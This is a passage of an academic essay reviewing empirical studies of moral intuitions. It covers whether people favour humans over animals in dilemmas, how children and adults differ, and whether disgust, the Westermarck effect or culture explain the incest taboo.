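Petrinovich, O'Neill and Jorgensen (1993), in *An empirical study of moral intuitions*, gave university students a questionnaire with two moral dilemmas to find out what influenced their choices. The strongest influences were species, Nazism and kinship. The number of individuals at risk mattered less, and whether a species was endangered mattered only slightly.

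Petrinovich and colleagues presented the study as a step towards an evolutionary ethics. The effect of kinship fits that aim well, since Hamilton's rule predicts it. But Nazism is only about a century old, so its effect shows that a strong influence on people's choices need not be a specific evolved response. Students may have an evolved readiness to turn against dangerous outsiders, but they had to learn that Nazis belong in that category. The strength of the preference for humans is therefore weak evidence about where it came from.

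The largest survey is the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable accident. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The scenarios varied in nine respects, including the number, age and species of the possible victims, and all the animals were pets. For each respect, the researchers calculated how much more likely people were to spare one kind of victim than the other, averaged over everything else. For example, the probability of sparing the young was 0.49 higher than that of sparing the old. The three strongest preferences were for humans over pets, more lives over fewer and the young over the old.

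Nearly half a million visitors also answered questions about themselves. Men and more religious people were slightly more inclined to spare humans, with differences below 0.1 on the same scale. No preference reversed with sex, age, education, income, politics or religion.

Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues grouped 130 of them into three clusters by the similarity of their answers. The preference for humans over pets was much weaker in the southern cluster, which contains Latin America, France and some places once under French rule. The comparison used standardised scores, which measure a country's distance from the average relative to the spread between countries, so a large gap could still be a modest difference in how often people spared the human.

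Visitors chose to take part, so the survey does not represent whole populations. Even if it did, worldwide agreement could come from a shared, evolved preference for humans or from growing up under laws and religions that put humans first.

The survey found strong public preferences about both species and age, but such preferences don't always become rules. In 2017 a German ethics commission on automated driving gave human life priority over animal life in unavoidable accidents, but it prohibited any distinction between people by age.

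### Species or intelligence?

Humans can reason, talk and plan far better than pets, so people might save the human because of these abilities rather than because of species. In *Humans first*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the two explanations in six studies with 2,217 participants.

In the first study, 250 Americans read about mentally impaired humans and chimpanzees who were solving puzzles for scientists. Some of each species had lower mental capacities and acted mostly on instinct. Others had some language, made simple plans, and could feel grief and guilt. Participants also read that all of them could suffer equally. They then imagined that two of these individuals had a fatal disease and that there was medicine for only one.

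When the human and the chimpanzee both had the higher capacities, 78 per cent of participants favoured the human. When only the chimpanzee had them, 66 per cent still favoured the human, 14 per cent favoured the chimpanzee and the rest thought both choices equally right. A second study, with 253 people, included imaginary chimpanzees at least as intelligent as a normal human.

| Mental capacities in the second study | Favoured the human | Either equally right | Favoured the chimpanzee |
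|---|---|---|---|
| Human's higher | 85% | 13% | 2% |
| Equal | 70% | 27% | 3% |
| Chimpanzee's higher | 53% | 18% | 29% |

Species matters to many people apart from intelligence, since 70 per cent favoured the human when capacities were equal. Intelligence matters too, since the first column falls from 85 to 53 per cent. The 53 per cent figure is not reliably above half, so we cannot conclude that most adults put humans first however intelligent the animal is.

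Participants might have doubted that the chimpanzees were as clever as described. In the first study, the researchers excluded people who rated a chimpanzee's capacities below those of the equivalent human, and the pattern was the same when they included those people. Participants may also have considered things the story left out, such as the human's grieving family, and this is harder to rule out.

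Caviola, Schubert and colleagues also asked participants whom a non-human should save. Many thought that every individual should put its own species first. This resembles group loyalty, which may well have evolved. Others tended to think that even a non-human should save the human, which is closer to a doctrine that human life has special worth. People who make the same choice in a dilemma can therefore be acting on different principles.

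### Children and sinking boats

If humans had a simple innate ranking that put their own species first, young children should show it. Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021), in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, tested 207 American children aged five to nine and 222 American adults. They told participants that two boats were sinking and nobody on board could swim. The boats carried different numbers of humans, dogs or pigs, and participants could save one boat or say it was too hard to decide.

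When the choice was between one human and 100 dogs, 71 per cent of the children saved the dogs, while 61 per cent of the adults saved the human. The researchers therefore overstate the result for dogs when they say that almost all adults chose one human over even 100 dogs or pigs. Still, the difference between children and adults is very large, and it appeared even when each boat carried only one passenger.

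A replication in Poland tested 170 children aged six to nine and 178 adults, using toy figures and a runaway train instead of boats. The table compares the choices between one human and one animal.

| Choice | Children who saved the human | Adults who saved the human |
|---|---|---|
| Human or dog, United States | 35% | 85% |
| Human or pig, United States | 57% | 93% |
| Human or dog, Poland | 58% | 83% |
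| Human or chimpanzee, Poland | 72% | 89% |

Polish children almost never said that they couldn't decide, whereas over a third of the American children said so when choosing between a human and a dog. This may mostly explain why Polish children seem much more partial to humans than American children do. Of the American children who did choose, 56 per cent saved the human, almost the same as in Poland.

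Wilks and colleagues checked whether young children were simply picking the bigger number by asking participants whether they would save one human or ten plates. The pattern remained when they excluded children who chose the plates. They then tested whether children were reporting whom they liked rather than what they thought was morally right. In this second study, 61 children and 64 adults said what "Mr. X", a man who always does the right thing, would do. The children's answers favoured humans slightly more than in the first study, but far less than the adults' did, so the age difference appears in moral judgements as well as in personal preferences.

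### Do children care less about species?

Children might favour humans less because they care less about species or about intelligence. Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Speciesist*, tested both explanations with 58 children and 64 adults in the United States, and 94 children and 91 adults in Spain. The children were six to ten years old. Participants heard a story about magical snow that had made some people and monkeys very smart and others much less smart, and then chose whom to save from sinking boats.

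The researchers scored each answer as −1 for saving the person, 0 for being unable to decide and 1 for saving the monkey. When the person and the monkey were equally smart, adults averaged −0.62 in the United States and −0.60 in Spain, while children averaged −0.14 and −0.18. When a "super smart" monkey was more intelligent than any human, children in both countries leaned towards the monkey, averaging 0.41 and 0.45, while adults still leaned slightly towards the person. Children therefore seem to give less weight to species itself. The evidence on intelligence is mixed, because Spanish children favoured the smarter of two people about as much as Spanish adults did, but American children showed no preference between them.

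An average near zero can also come from guessing. In four of the five choices between a person and a monkey, the American children's average was so close to zero that random answers could easily have produced it. Guessing probably doesn't explain all the results, since Spanish children reliably favoured the smarter of two monkeys and the children in the 2021 study treated pigs quite differently from dogs. But it could make the age difference look larger than it is.

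The adults were also less partial to humans than the earlier study suggests. When Spanish adults chose between one person and five equally smart monkeys, they split almost evenly, and children did not differ significantly from them. Caviola, Wilks and colleagues find this result hard to interpret because species, intelligence and numbers may interact in complicated ways.

### Learned, or slow to mature?

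Wilks and colleagues suggest that the strong adult preference is an ideology that people absorb from their society, probably during adolescence, when they learn more about how humans use animals. They accept that young children may have a weaker preference of their own. One of their arguments is that favouritism towards one's own group of humans appears by preschool age. An evolved preference for one's own species might be expected to appear about as early, but they found no significant increase in children's preference for humans between the ages of five and nine.

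However, a preference for humans could mature late without being learned, as puberty does. If so, it should appear at about the same age whatever people eat and wherever they live, whereas a learned preference should depend on their experiences.

For *The association between eating behaviour and moral views on animals*, Bagus, Thiede and colleagues (2026) surveyed 571 Germans aged 8 to 74, about a quarter of them vegetarian or vegan. Children's views were similar whether or not they ate meat. Agreement with statements such as "Animals are worth less than humans" rose fastest at around 17, though the true age could be anywhere from about 13 to 22. Agreement rose much more among meat-eaters than among vegetarians and vegans, whose scores stayed low at every age.

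This counts against the idea that the preference matures in everyone regardless of experience. But it doesn't show that eating meat causes the change, because people choose their diets. The same pattern would appear if teenagers who came to value animals less stopped being vegetarian, or if adults who valued animals highly gave up meat. Bagus and colleagues also surveyed different people at each age instead of following the same people as they grew up, and recruited some of the adults through vegetarian forums.

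*How Should We Treat Farmed Animals?* (McGuire, Fry and Faber, 2025) compared 89 adolescents (average age 13.5) with 113 adults and found the adolescents more speciesist. This finding also fits poorly with a steady process of maturing. However, the adults belonged to an earlier generation, so they may always have differed from today's teenagers.

#### Children outside Western cities

Most of the children in the dilemma studies grew up in Western cities, where many know animals mainly as pets and cartoon characters. Their affection for animals could also be learned. *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction* concludes that not all young children treat animals as if they were human, and that children acquire the habit in societies where contact with animals is rare. If that is right, the choices of American six-year-olds do not show what humans are like before culture affects them.

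Neldner, Maurits and colleagues (2026), in *Children and adults across 15 countries believe in human uniqueness of mind*, interviewed 1,025 children and adolescents and 190 adults in 33 urban and rural communities about animals' minds. Participants generally said that animals have thoughts and feelings, but in every society they mostly denied that animals think like humans. This view appeared early and stayed stable with age. Participants agreed less about whether animals have human-like feelings.

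The belief that human thought is special may therefore be close to universal, but because children already hold it, it cannot easily explain why adults save humans more often than children do. In the 2021 American study, children's ratings of the intelligence of humans, dogs and pigs were also similar to adults' ratings. Instead, the weight people give to species when a life is at stake seems to change with age.

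The Max Planck Society's *How people see animals* (2025) reports that rural children were less likely than urban children to attribute thoughts and feelings to animals. The researchers suggest this is because rural children more often meet dangerous animals and livestock, while urban children see more books and films in which animals look and behave like people. This fits the idea that experience shapes children's views of animals. But the interviewers did not ask whose life mattered more, and the samples from some countries were small (25 people in Namibia and 26 in Turkey).

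It would be most useful to know how young children in herding or hunting communities answer the dilemmas. If they already favoured humans as strongly as adults do, early experience with animals would be a likely cause. If they answered like children in American cities and their answers changed at the same age, maturation would be a much more plausible explanation. Current evidence fits a weak early preference for humans that culture strengthens, but it does not rule out that maturation also contributes.

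### Pets, farm animals and chimpanzees

People value some animals much more than others, as we would expect if the preference for humans is a by-product of responses to companions and group members. On average, American children who regularly spent time with a dog slightly favoured dogs over humans, while other children slightly favoured humans. Contact with dogs may have caused this difference, or families who care more about animals may be more likely to have a dog. Adults who had regular contact with dogs still strongly favoured humans, though somewhat less than other adults did.

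The results for chimpanzees are particularly hard to explain by biological closeness. Chimpanzees are much closer relatives of humans than dogs are, yet Polish children and adults both favoured humans more strongly over chimpanzees than over dogs. Intelligence doesn't explain this among the adults, who rated chimpanzees as smarter than dogs. Dogs have lived with people for thousands of years and respond well to human gestures and moods, so they may trigger the feelings that people have for companions.

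The distinction between pets and food also depends on culture. Some societies eat dogs and others hold cows sacred. Neldner and colleagues mention South Korean adults who approve of keeping dogs as pets but say they would oppose a ban on dog meat. In Britain, according to a summary by the food research group TABLE, children are less likely than adults to class farm animals as food rather than pets. An evolved attachment to companions could help explain why people love particular animals, but culture seems to determine which species people keep as companions.

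### Saving, hurting and feeding

All the rescues in these studies were imaginary, and almost all involved nameless victims. Wilks and colleagues suspect that many children would save a boat carrying their mother over a boat with any number of animals, and that many adults would save a puppy over ten serial killers. Someone who chooses a nameless human over a nameless dog in a study might also act differently in a real fire with the family dog inside.

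The answer also depends on what is at stake. The Polish researchers asked who should get a snack that humans, dogs and chimpanzees all love. The dog was the most popular choice among both children (71 per cent) and adults (61 per cent), although 83 per cent of these adults had chosen to save a human over a dog. People may have thought that a dog would find it harder to get food for itself, or they may just have been used to feeding dogs.

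People also weigh suffering and death differently for animals and humans. In the first of three studies in *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives*, Myers, Preston and Sanborn (2025) asked 149 North Americans to compare someone who kills victims painlessly for fun with someone who tortures victims and releases them. On a scale from 1 (torture is much worse) to 7 (killing is much worse), participants on average judged torture worse for animal victims (3.0) and killing worse for human victims (4.5).

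In the second study, 161 British students compared torture and killing for 22 victims. They judged torture worse than killing for all 11 animals and for seven of the 11 humans, including a baby and a bus driver. For the other four humans, they judged neither clearly worse. They leaned further towards torture being worse when the victim was an animal. The third study found that, after accounting for beliefs about the victims' minds, species itself mattered less in judgements about suffering than in judgements about death. Dilemmas about lives may therefore make people seem more indifferent to animals than they are.

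### What people say and what they eat

Eating is a real choice, but it can also be a misleading guide to values. Faunalytics' *More Evidence That Children Think Differently Than Adults About Animals* describes a survey in which 84 per cent of the children ate meat but only 13 per cent thought that eating animals was okay. Another 36 per cent thought it was not, and the rest were ambivalent. Many children must therefore eat meat without approving of it. Parents decide most of what young children eat, and some children may not know much about where meat comes from.

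Adults' judgements match their diets more closely. In the German survey, meat-eaters were more likely to accept meat-eating than to condemn it from about the age of ten, and their acceptance rose fastest at around 14. Some people resolve the conflict by giving up meat, but others seem to lower their opinion of animals. *Increased perception of the experience dimension of the animal mind* describes research in which people credited animals bound for an abattoir with less of a mind than animals bound for a pasture. If adults adjust their view of animals to suit their diets, part of the preference for human lives may be a result of eating animals rather than the reason people feel free to eat them.

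## From private feeling to public rule: experiments, ethnography and law

If people think less of animals because they eat them, the practice comes first and the attitude follows. Ruse and Wilson proposed the opposite order for incest, with the inhibition first and the prohibition later, but did not explain how one led to the other. It is not obvious why a man who has no wish to sleep with his sister would want to punish a neighbour for committing incest.

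### Two gaps between the aversion and the taboo

The Westermarck effect is an aversion to sex with anyone a person grew up with, whereas the taboo forbids sex between siblings. The representation problem, which the philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out in 1983, is that the aversion and the taboo apply to different people. The taboo covers a brother raised in another town, even though he should not trigger the aversion. It may not cover an unrelated child raised in the same house, who should trigger it. Williams argued that if the aversion had produced a rule, it would have been a rule against sex with childhood companions.

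Arthur Wolf's Taiwanese records are some of the best evidence for the aversion, but he also raised the moralization problem. A person's aversion to doing something does not by itself explain a taboo against anyone doing it.

Cofnas thinks both problems affect many evolutionary explanations of morality, including those of family duties. A mother's love inclines her to help her own children. The moral rule is that all parents ought to look after theirs, but if she cared only about her own, we would expect her to want other parents to put her children ahead of their own. The evolved response also depends on cues such as growing up together, so it might lead her to favour a childhood friend over a cousin she barely knows, although under the moral rule she may owe more to the cousin.

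People do not necessarily make rules in favour of whatever they strongly want to do. Wanting to do something does not by itself give a person any reason to care whether others do it, and strong desires can just as easily lead to rules against acting on them, as with theft.

The philosopher Neven Sesardic proposed a solution to the representation problem in 1998. He argued that the rule depends on what people think causes their aversion, not on what actually causes it. A woman who notices that she has no interest in the boy she grew up with will look for an explanation, and "he is my brother" comes to mind much more easily than "I spent my early childhood with him". She experiences her aversion as about brothers, so any rule she supports will also be about brothers.

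Cofnas answers that this assumes part of what it should explain. "Brother" and "sister" are such natural categories today because societies have rules about how siblings should treat each other, including the rule against incest. Before such rules existed, a child's closest companions probably included unrelated children, and siblings born many years apart may not have been close. For some reason, "childhood companion" did not become an important category, though it could have.

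This answer is weaker than it looks. Cofnas accepts that childbirth is conspicuous, so early humans could probably tell who had the same mother. A shared rule also needs a category that other people can check. A whole village knows who a child's mother is, but few people could say how many years two adults once lived together. Laws often use such substitutes, such as a voting age in place of maturity, which officials cannot measure. So it would not be very surprising if a feeling about companions led to a rule about siblings.

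The moralization problem is harder, and Sesardic's argument does not solve it. Even if a woman finds the idea of sex with her brother repellent because he is her brother, that alone gives her no reason to forbid incest to anyone else. Westermarck thought that aversions shared by most people readily turn into moral disapproval. Cofnas calls this the vicarious disgust hypothesis and divides it into the claims that other people's incest disgusts us and that we condemn what disgusts us. Good evidence supports the first claim, including the disgust the Finnish students felt at incest between people they did not know. Psychologists have tested the second in dozens of experiments.

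### Does disgust make people condemn?

Disgust and condemnation often occur together, and Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, distinguish three possible reasons. Judging an act wrong might cause disgust, disgust might make people judge a wrong act more harshly, or disgust might make people condemn an act they would otherwise think innocent. If the incest taboo began with the aversion, as Westermarck believed, the third must be possible, because before the taboo existed there was no rule for disgust to strengthen.

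The best-known evidence is the study Prinz mentions, *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe* (Wheatley and Haidt, 2005). Wheatley and Haidt used hypnosis to make people feel disgust at an arbitrary word, "often" for some and "take" for others, and told them to forget the instruction. Participants then read short stories about wrongdoing and rated how wrong and how disgusting each act was from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, the 45 people who had forgotten the instruction gave an average wrongness rating of 74 when a story contained their word and 65 when it did not. In the second, with 63 people, the averages were 73 and 70, a small difference that was statistically significant in only one of two tests.

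The second experiment also included a story in which nobody does anything wrong. Dan, a student council representative, chooses discussion topics that will interest both professors and students. His average wrongness rating was 2.7 without the disgust word and 14 with it. Some participants looked for something to hold against him, and one wrote, "It just seems like he's up to something."

Cofnas, following the philosopher Joshua May, objects that a rating of 14 out of 100 still means "not wrong". That is a fair reading of the average, but the average would also have been about 14 if five sixths of the participants had rated Dan's conduct at 2.7 and the rest at 70. Wheatley and Haidt say that some participants did condemn him. Their result therefore suggests that a flash of disgust can occasionally make someone judge an innocent act wrong, at least among people who are very easy to hypnotise.

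The same data show that an act can be very disgusting without seeming especially immoral. When their word was absent, participants in the first experiment rated a man who ate his dead dog far more disgusting than a shoplifter (84 versus 20) but slightly less immoral (66 versus 68).

Landy and Goodwin combined the results of 50 experiments, 19 of them unpublished, on whether disgust makes moral judgements harsher. In each one, the source of the disgust was unrelated to the act that participants judged. Researchers used foul smells, bitter drinks, and a film scene in which a drug addict searches a filthy toilet. In a smaller set of 13 studies, participants judged acts that are not normally moral matters. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations.

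| Effect of disgust | All studies | Published | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsher judgement of wrong acts | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Harsher judgement of acts that are not normally moral matters | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.14 |

With an effect of 0.11, a randomly chosen participant from the disgust group would be harsher than one from the comparison group about 53 times in 100. This effect disappeared when Landy and Goodwin corrected for studies that researchers had probably run but not published. Even 0.11 may be too high, because some of the methods gave participants something to disapprove of. For example, someone filling in a questionnaire at a greasy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter. Westermarck's explanation depends on the effect in the second row, which is larger but less certain. The unpublished studies alone do not reliably show it.

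A newer meta-analysis, *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025), reports a bigger effect. The average was 0.40 across 101 studies, and 0.30 in the 61 that looked at momentary disgust rather than a lasting sensitivity to it. Salvo and colleagues found little statistical sign of publication bias, but they included only published work, and the unpublished studies in Landy and Goodwin's analysis showed almost no effect. They also counted political and religious attitudes as moral judgements, and when a study covered several kinds of wrongdoing, they chose which to include partly on the basis of their own theory. Landy and Goodwin's lower estimate therefore seems safer.

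People who are easily disgusted tend to make stricter moral judgements. *Specificity Versus Generality* (Donner, Azaad and colleagues, 2023) found a correlation of 0.23 between disgust sensitivity and moral judgement in data from 72,443 people, so the two share about 5 per cent of their variation. The correlation does not show which causes which. Landy and Goodwin suggest that strict people may pay more attention to other people's poor hygiene and so feel disgust more often, and that political conservatism could contribute to both traits.

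These experiments with smells and films may underestimate the effect of disgust at incest, or miss it almost entirely. A person who knows that a bad smell comes from a bin has good reason to ignore it when judging a shoplifter, but disgust at incest comes from thinking about incest itself.

### Judgements without reasons

If disgust at the act itself produces the condemnation, people should go on condemning incest even when they have no other reason to. In 2000 Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues tested this with a story about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who are travelling in France. They decide to have sex once, using two forms of contraception. They both enjoy it and keep it secret, which makes them feel closer. The researchers read the story to about 30 American students and argued against every reason the students gave for objecting.

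Only 20 per cent of the students approved at first, and 32 per cent by the end. Many of the others gave up one reason after another and finally said they just knew it was wrong but couldn't explain why. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding. He concluded that a flash of revulsion had produced the judgement, and that the students had looked for reasons only afterwards.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that people did not believe the story. They asked 24 students to rate how believable its details were, from 0 to 100. The students accepted that the couple would keep their secret (83), but not that their relationship would be unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them (20).

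In a second study, 21 of 28 students condemned the couple. An interviewer told 19 of the 21 that no harm had occurred or would occur, and none changed their minds. Fifteen of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. All 21 still expected the incest to have bad consequences, even though they looked like typical cases of dumbfounding. When the researchers pointed out the contradiction, most of the students they asked said they had felt pressure to drop their reasons or had assumed they were supposed to ignore harm.

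The third study looked for people who really had no reason for their judgement. Of 53 students, only 14 believed both that Julie and Mark had done no harm and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of the 14 had still said that the act was not OK. In interviews, one changed her verdict, another changed her principle, a third explained that he had only meant to describe what society thinks, and the fourth kept a judgement he could not support.

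People's belief that the relationship would suffer predicted their condemnation much better than their disgust did. Once Royzman and colleagues controlled for this belief, disgust had no significant effect, though a modest effect could easily go undetected in a study of 53 people. Landy and Goodwin describe an earlier experiment by Royzman and others about a scenario in which someone had to commit incest to prevent a serious harm. People's judgements depended mainly on which choice they thought would do less harm, not on how much disgust they felt.

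But the expectation of harm may itself come from the feeling. Royzman and colleagues accept that people are quick to see harm in whatever they think is wrong. Someone who finds incest revolting will probably find it hard to imagine that it did not harm Julie and Mark.

McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or rationalizations*, add that agreeing with a reason does not show that it led to the judgement. For example, a man who won't go swimming because he can't be bothered to change may still agree that the beach will be crowded. In their study, 110 people read the story, and 20 chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". By Royzman's standard, only 14 people had no reason available, and none of them chose that answer.

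However, 12 of the 22 people who saw nothing wrong with the incest had endorsed one of the supposed reasons for condemning it, so endorsing a reason was a poor guide to what people thought of the act. When McHugh and colleagues excluded only those who had also given the reason in their own words, 52 people remained, and eight of them (15 per cent) could not say why the act was wrong. This result may overstate the support for Haidt, since a person can have a reason and not bother to type it.

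Other studies found similar figures. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017), 20 per cent of a college sample and 16 per cent of an online sample admitted to having no reason. *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found much the same response to the story of Julie and Mark in China (7 of 42 people) and India (33 of 181). But 26 per cent of the Indian participants had no reason for condemning a man who pushes someone off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. That act is not especially disgusting, so being unable to give a reason is not specifically a sign of disgust.

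Moral dumbfounding therefore seems to be real but much less common than Haidt's interviews suggested. It is also weak evidence that an evolved feeling produced a judgement. People often follow rules they learned as children without hearing the reasons, and they may be just as unable to defend those rules.

### Societies whose rules go against the feeling

Cofnas lists several societies that let at least some siblings marry. If feelings dictated rules, we would expect a taboo on sibling incest wherever brothers and sisters grow up together. In Egypt under Roman rule, ordinary people married their siblings for at least two and a half centuries, and seem to have preferred such marriages. The historian Sabine Huebner has argued that many of these husbands were really adopted sons, but other historians disagree. Zoroastrians practised marriage between siblings, and between parents and children,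 for about fifteen hundred years, and their religious authorities strongly encouraged it. Some other societies had a taboo but exempted their ruling families.

These cases show that an aversion does not always lead to a taboo, but they do not show that Egyptians or Zoroastrians lacked the aversion. A marriage record does not show whether the couple were attracted to each other. We would not know that Taiwan's minor marriages often went badly if the registers had not also recorded births and divorces. Families in Egypt may have wanted such marriages for reasons like keeping property together, whatever the couple felt.

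Many traditional societies had no norm about sibling incest, according to work by Nancy Thornhill that Cofnas cites. People there may not have minded it, or, as Prinz's argument would suggest, so few may have wanted to do it that there was no need to forbid it. We therefore can't infer much about people's feelings from the missing rule, though it is good evidence that a widespread aversion does not automatically become a prohibition.

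The evidence for an evolved preference for relatives is at least as strong as the evidence for an evolved aversion to incest, but some moral rules endorse this preference while others forbid acting on it. Most people think that parents should put their own children first, but many would want to punish an official who gave a job to his son. Cofnas notes that all nomadic foragers, and many other societies, perhaps all, prohibit some forms of favouritism towards family. The preference explains why people need such rules, since nobody would forbid nepotism if nobody were tempted by it, but the rules forbid what the preference inclines people to do.

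#### The Church and cousin marriage

In the fourth century the Christian Church began to prohibit cousin marriage, along with polygyny and adoption. Pope Gregory I later defended the ban on cousin marriage by saying experience had shown that the children of cousins could not thrive. The Church may also have had a financial motive, as the anthropologist Jack Goody argued. All three bans made people more likely to die without heirs, in which case the Church inherited their property.

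Jonathan Schulz and colleagues argued in 2019 that the Western Church's ban on cousin marriage weakened large kin groups and gradually made Western people more individualistic, less conformist, less loyal to their own group and more willing to help strangers. If they are right, some of the generosity that Western students show in economic games is a distant result of a rule about marriage. However, their main evidence is that these traits are more common in places with a longer history under the Western Church, and those places also differ from others in many other ways.

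The ban may also have led people to dislike cousin marriage. Marriage between first cousins used to be common in the West, and many other cultures still accept or encourage it, but Westerners now generally treat it as taboo. The Westermarck effect cannot easily explain this, because most children do not live with their cousins. The long-standing ban is a more likely explanation.

### What moral codes have in common

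Some moral judgements recur across many societies, though. The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues (2019) searched descriptions of 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. The judgement was favourable in 961 of the 962 cases they found. The exception was in Chuuk, Micronesia, where stealing openly could be admired as a sign of dominance.

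This agreement is impressive but very general. A society can praise people for helping relatives and still punish nepotism, and respect for property does not settle who owns what. Curry and colleagues also chose behaviours that help people cooperate, so their result is little evidence about rules on food or sex. Cofnas replies, as Prinz does, that similar problems often lead to similar solutions.

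The philosopher Shaun Nichols suggested a less direct way for feelings to shape moral codes. People make rules for many reasons, but they are more likely to remember and pass on a rule against something that already upsets or disgusts them. Nichols tested this on a guide to manners for boys that the Dutch scholar Erasmus published in 1530. Rules against disgusting behaviour, such as wiping one's nose on one's clothes, had survived into modern manners more often than other rules, such as laying a napkin over the left shoulder.

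A single book of manners is weak evidence for a theory about morality. The rules about mucus and spit may also have survived because they help prevent disease. Still, the theory avoids the moralization problem, since the feeling doesn't have to create the rule. It could also explain how weak effects in experiments fit with strong patterns across societies. Suppose each generation keeps 90 per cent of its ordinary rules and 95 per cent of the rules that a strong feeling supports. After 20 generations, or roughly 500 years, 12 per cent of the ordinary rules would be left, compared with 36 per cent of the others.

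A Scottish petition shows how strong feelings might protect an existing rule from debate. In January 2016, a committee of the Scottish Parliament considered a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues describe how the committee unanimously rejected it in less than a minute without discussing the petition's arguments, which included a claim that the law violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The committee's chair reportedly called the idea "abhorrent".

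### Where the incest taboo came from

Nichols's theory explains why a taboo might last, but not why anyone proposed it. People may have noticed what happened to the children of incest. The anthropologist William Durham studied what people in 60 cultures believed would happen if someone broke an incest taboo. In 40 of the cultures, people mentioned punishment by society or by supernatural powers, and in half of those 40 they also mentioned harm to offspring. Belief in harm to offspring may have been more common than this, because Durham found it more often in cultures with fuller records.

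This explanation avoids both the representation problem and the moralization problem. The children of siblings are at risk of birth defects whether or not their parents grew up together, and a small community may have to help support a disabled child. Many people today condemn incest without thinking of birth defects, but this is compatible with the explanation because a taboo can outlast its original purpose. The incest taboo survived even though, for much of the twentieth century, most Western scientists believed that inbreeding was harmless.

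But people can also invent consequences to justify a rule they already have. In 16 of Durham's 60 cultures, people expected supernatural punishment for incest, most often disease or death. Some of the beliefs about unhealthy children could have arisen in the same way. Birth defects also don't explain why many societies forbid marriage with one kind of first cousin and encourage it with another, although both are equally close relatives.

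Durham also found that small populations whose members marry among themselves have less extensive taboos. Inbreeding does less harm in such populations because earlier inbreeding has already exposed and removed many harmful recessive genes. Durham thinks people adjusted their rules to the danger, though groups with better-suited rules might instead have survived more often. A simpler explanation is that a small community with a very broad taboo would soon run out of permitted partners.

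Shor and Simchai propose that families, like kibbutz peer groups, discourage romances that could split the group, and that the incest taboo serves this purpose. Cofnas replies that such a rule should cover all close-knit groups, not just families, and that nobody has a reason to care about romances in other people's families. His second objection seems too strong. Where households hunt or farm together, a bitter quarrel in one soon affects the others, and parents always have an interest in what happens between their own children. Cofnas accepts that worries about family cohesion may help maintain the taboo.

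The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss thought that human society began with the ban on incest within the family, because it forced families to find spouses elsewhere and so form alliances. The societies without a ban make it hard to believe that all society began this way. But groups whose families intermarried may well have cooperated better, so their rules could have spread. A more serious problem is that alliances depend on marriage, so they give no obvious reason to forbid sex between a brother and sister who will each marry someone else.

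#### Condemnation as a way to choose sides

None of these explanations fully accounts for why people condemn a couple like Julie and Mark, who are strangers to them and will have no children. The psychologists Peter DeScioli and Robert Kurzban approach the problem by looking at how people take sides in disputes. When two members of a community quarrel, the others have to decide whom to support, and each is safer on the larger side. If everyone supports the more powerful person, that person can exploit the rest. If everyone supports their own friends, the community may split into two equal camps and fight for a long time. But if everyone opposes whoever has done something on an agreed list of wrongs, nearly all of them will be on the same side.

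On this view, condemning other people is useful because it coordinates those who do it, even if the act they condemn is harmless. That would solve the moralization problem, since a rule for choosing sides has to be about other people's conduct. But it doesn't explain why people condemn incest in particular, because almost any act would serve as long as everyone knew it was forbidden.

Shared aversions could fill that gap. A ban on something few people want to do burdens few people and has few opponents. Landy and Goodwin mention a related theory, from a team that included DeScioli and Kurzban, that disgust evolved to help people avoid disease and later also came to help groups coordinate punishment.

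It is hard to test whether people condemn in order to choose sides, because people who only wanted to prevent harm would condemn many of the same acts. The clearest evidence would be widespread condemnation of acts that the condemners believe are harmless. Royzman's results count against incest being such a case, since most people who condemned Julie and Mark expected harm.

The incest taboo may have had different origins in different places, and several causes could have combined in one place. Most people had no desire for their siblings, some had seen sick children born to close relatives, and parents did not want rivalries at home, so a ban would have been easy to introduce and keep.

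### Dictating, biasing and overriding

Feelings might determine rules, make some rules more likely to last than others, or be overridden by rules that oppose them. The evidence best supports the second possibility, which would explain why taboos on sibling incest are so widespread without being universal, and which requires only a small effect on each person's judgement. The support is mostly indirect, because few researchers have tracked rules over centuries to see which ones last.

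Rules that override feelings are also well documented, but they often seem to need continual support. Zoroastrian priests promoted marriage within the family, and Taiwanese parents arranged their children's marriages. Even then, the feeling persisted, judging by the divorces in Taiwan.

The claim that feelings determine rules has the least support. Disgust at an act rarely seems to be enough to make people condemn it, and societies that presumably share the same aversion to sibling marriage have banned it, ignored it or encouraged it. The same feeling can also support one rule and create the need for another. Love for one's children, for example, supports the duty to feed them but is also why people need laws against nepotism.

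## Does an evolved origin support or undermine a value?

Parents who learn that their love for their children evolved still have to decide when to act on it. They might think it a good reason to feed their child but a bad reason to give the child a government job. Here, a response is a value if it gives a person good reason to act, and an error in valuing if it makes the person treat something as more or less important than it is. Many responses are neither. For example, someone can dislike coriander without thinking that anyone ought to.

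An error in valuing is also different from a biological mistake. Unrelated people who grew up together and feel no sexual desire for each other have not misjudged what matters. A couple who love their adopted baby may be responding to cues that once identified people's own offspring, but hardly anyone would say they should love the child less.

### Origins and reasons

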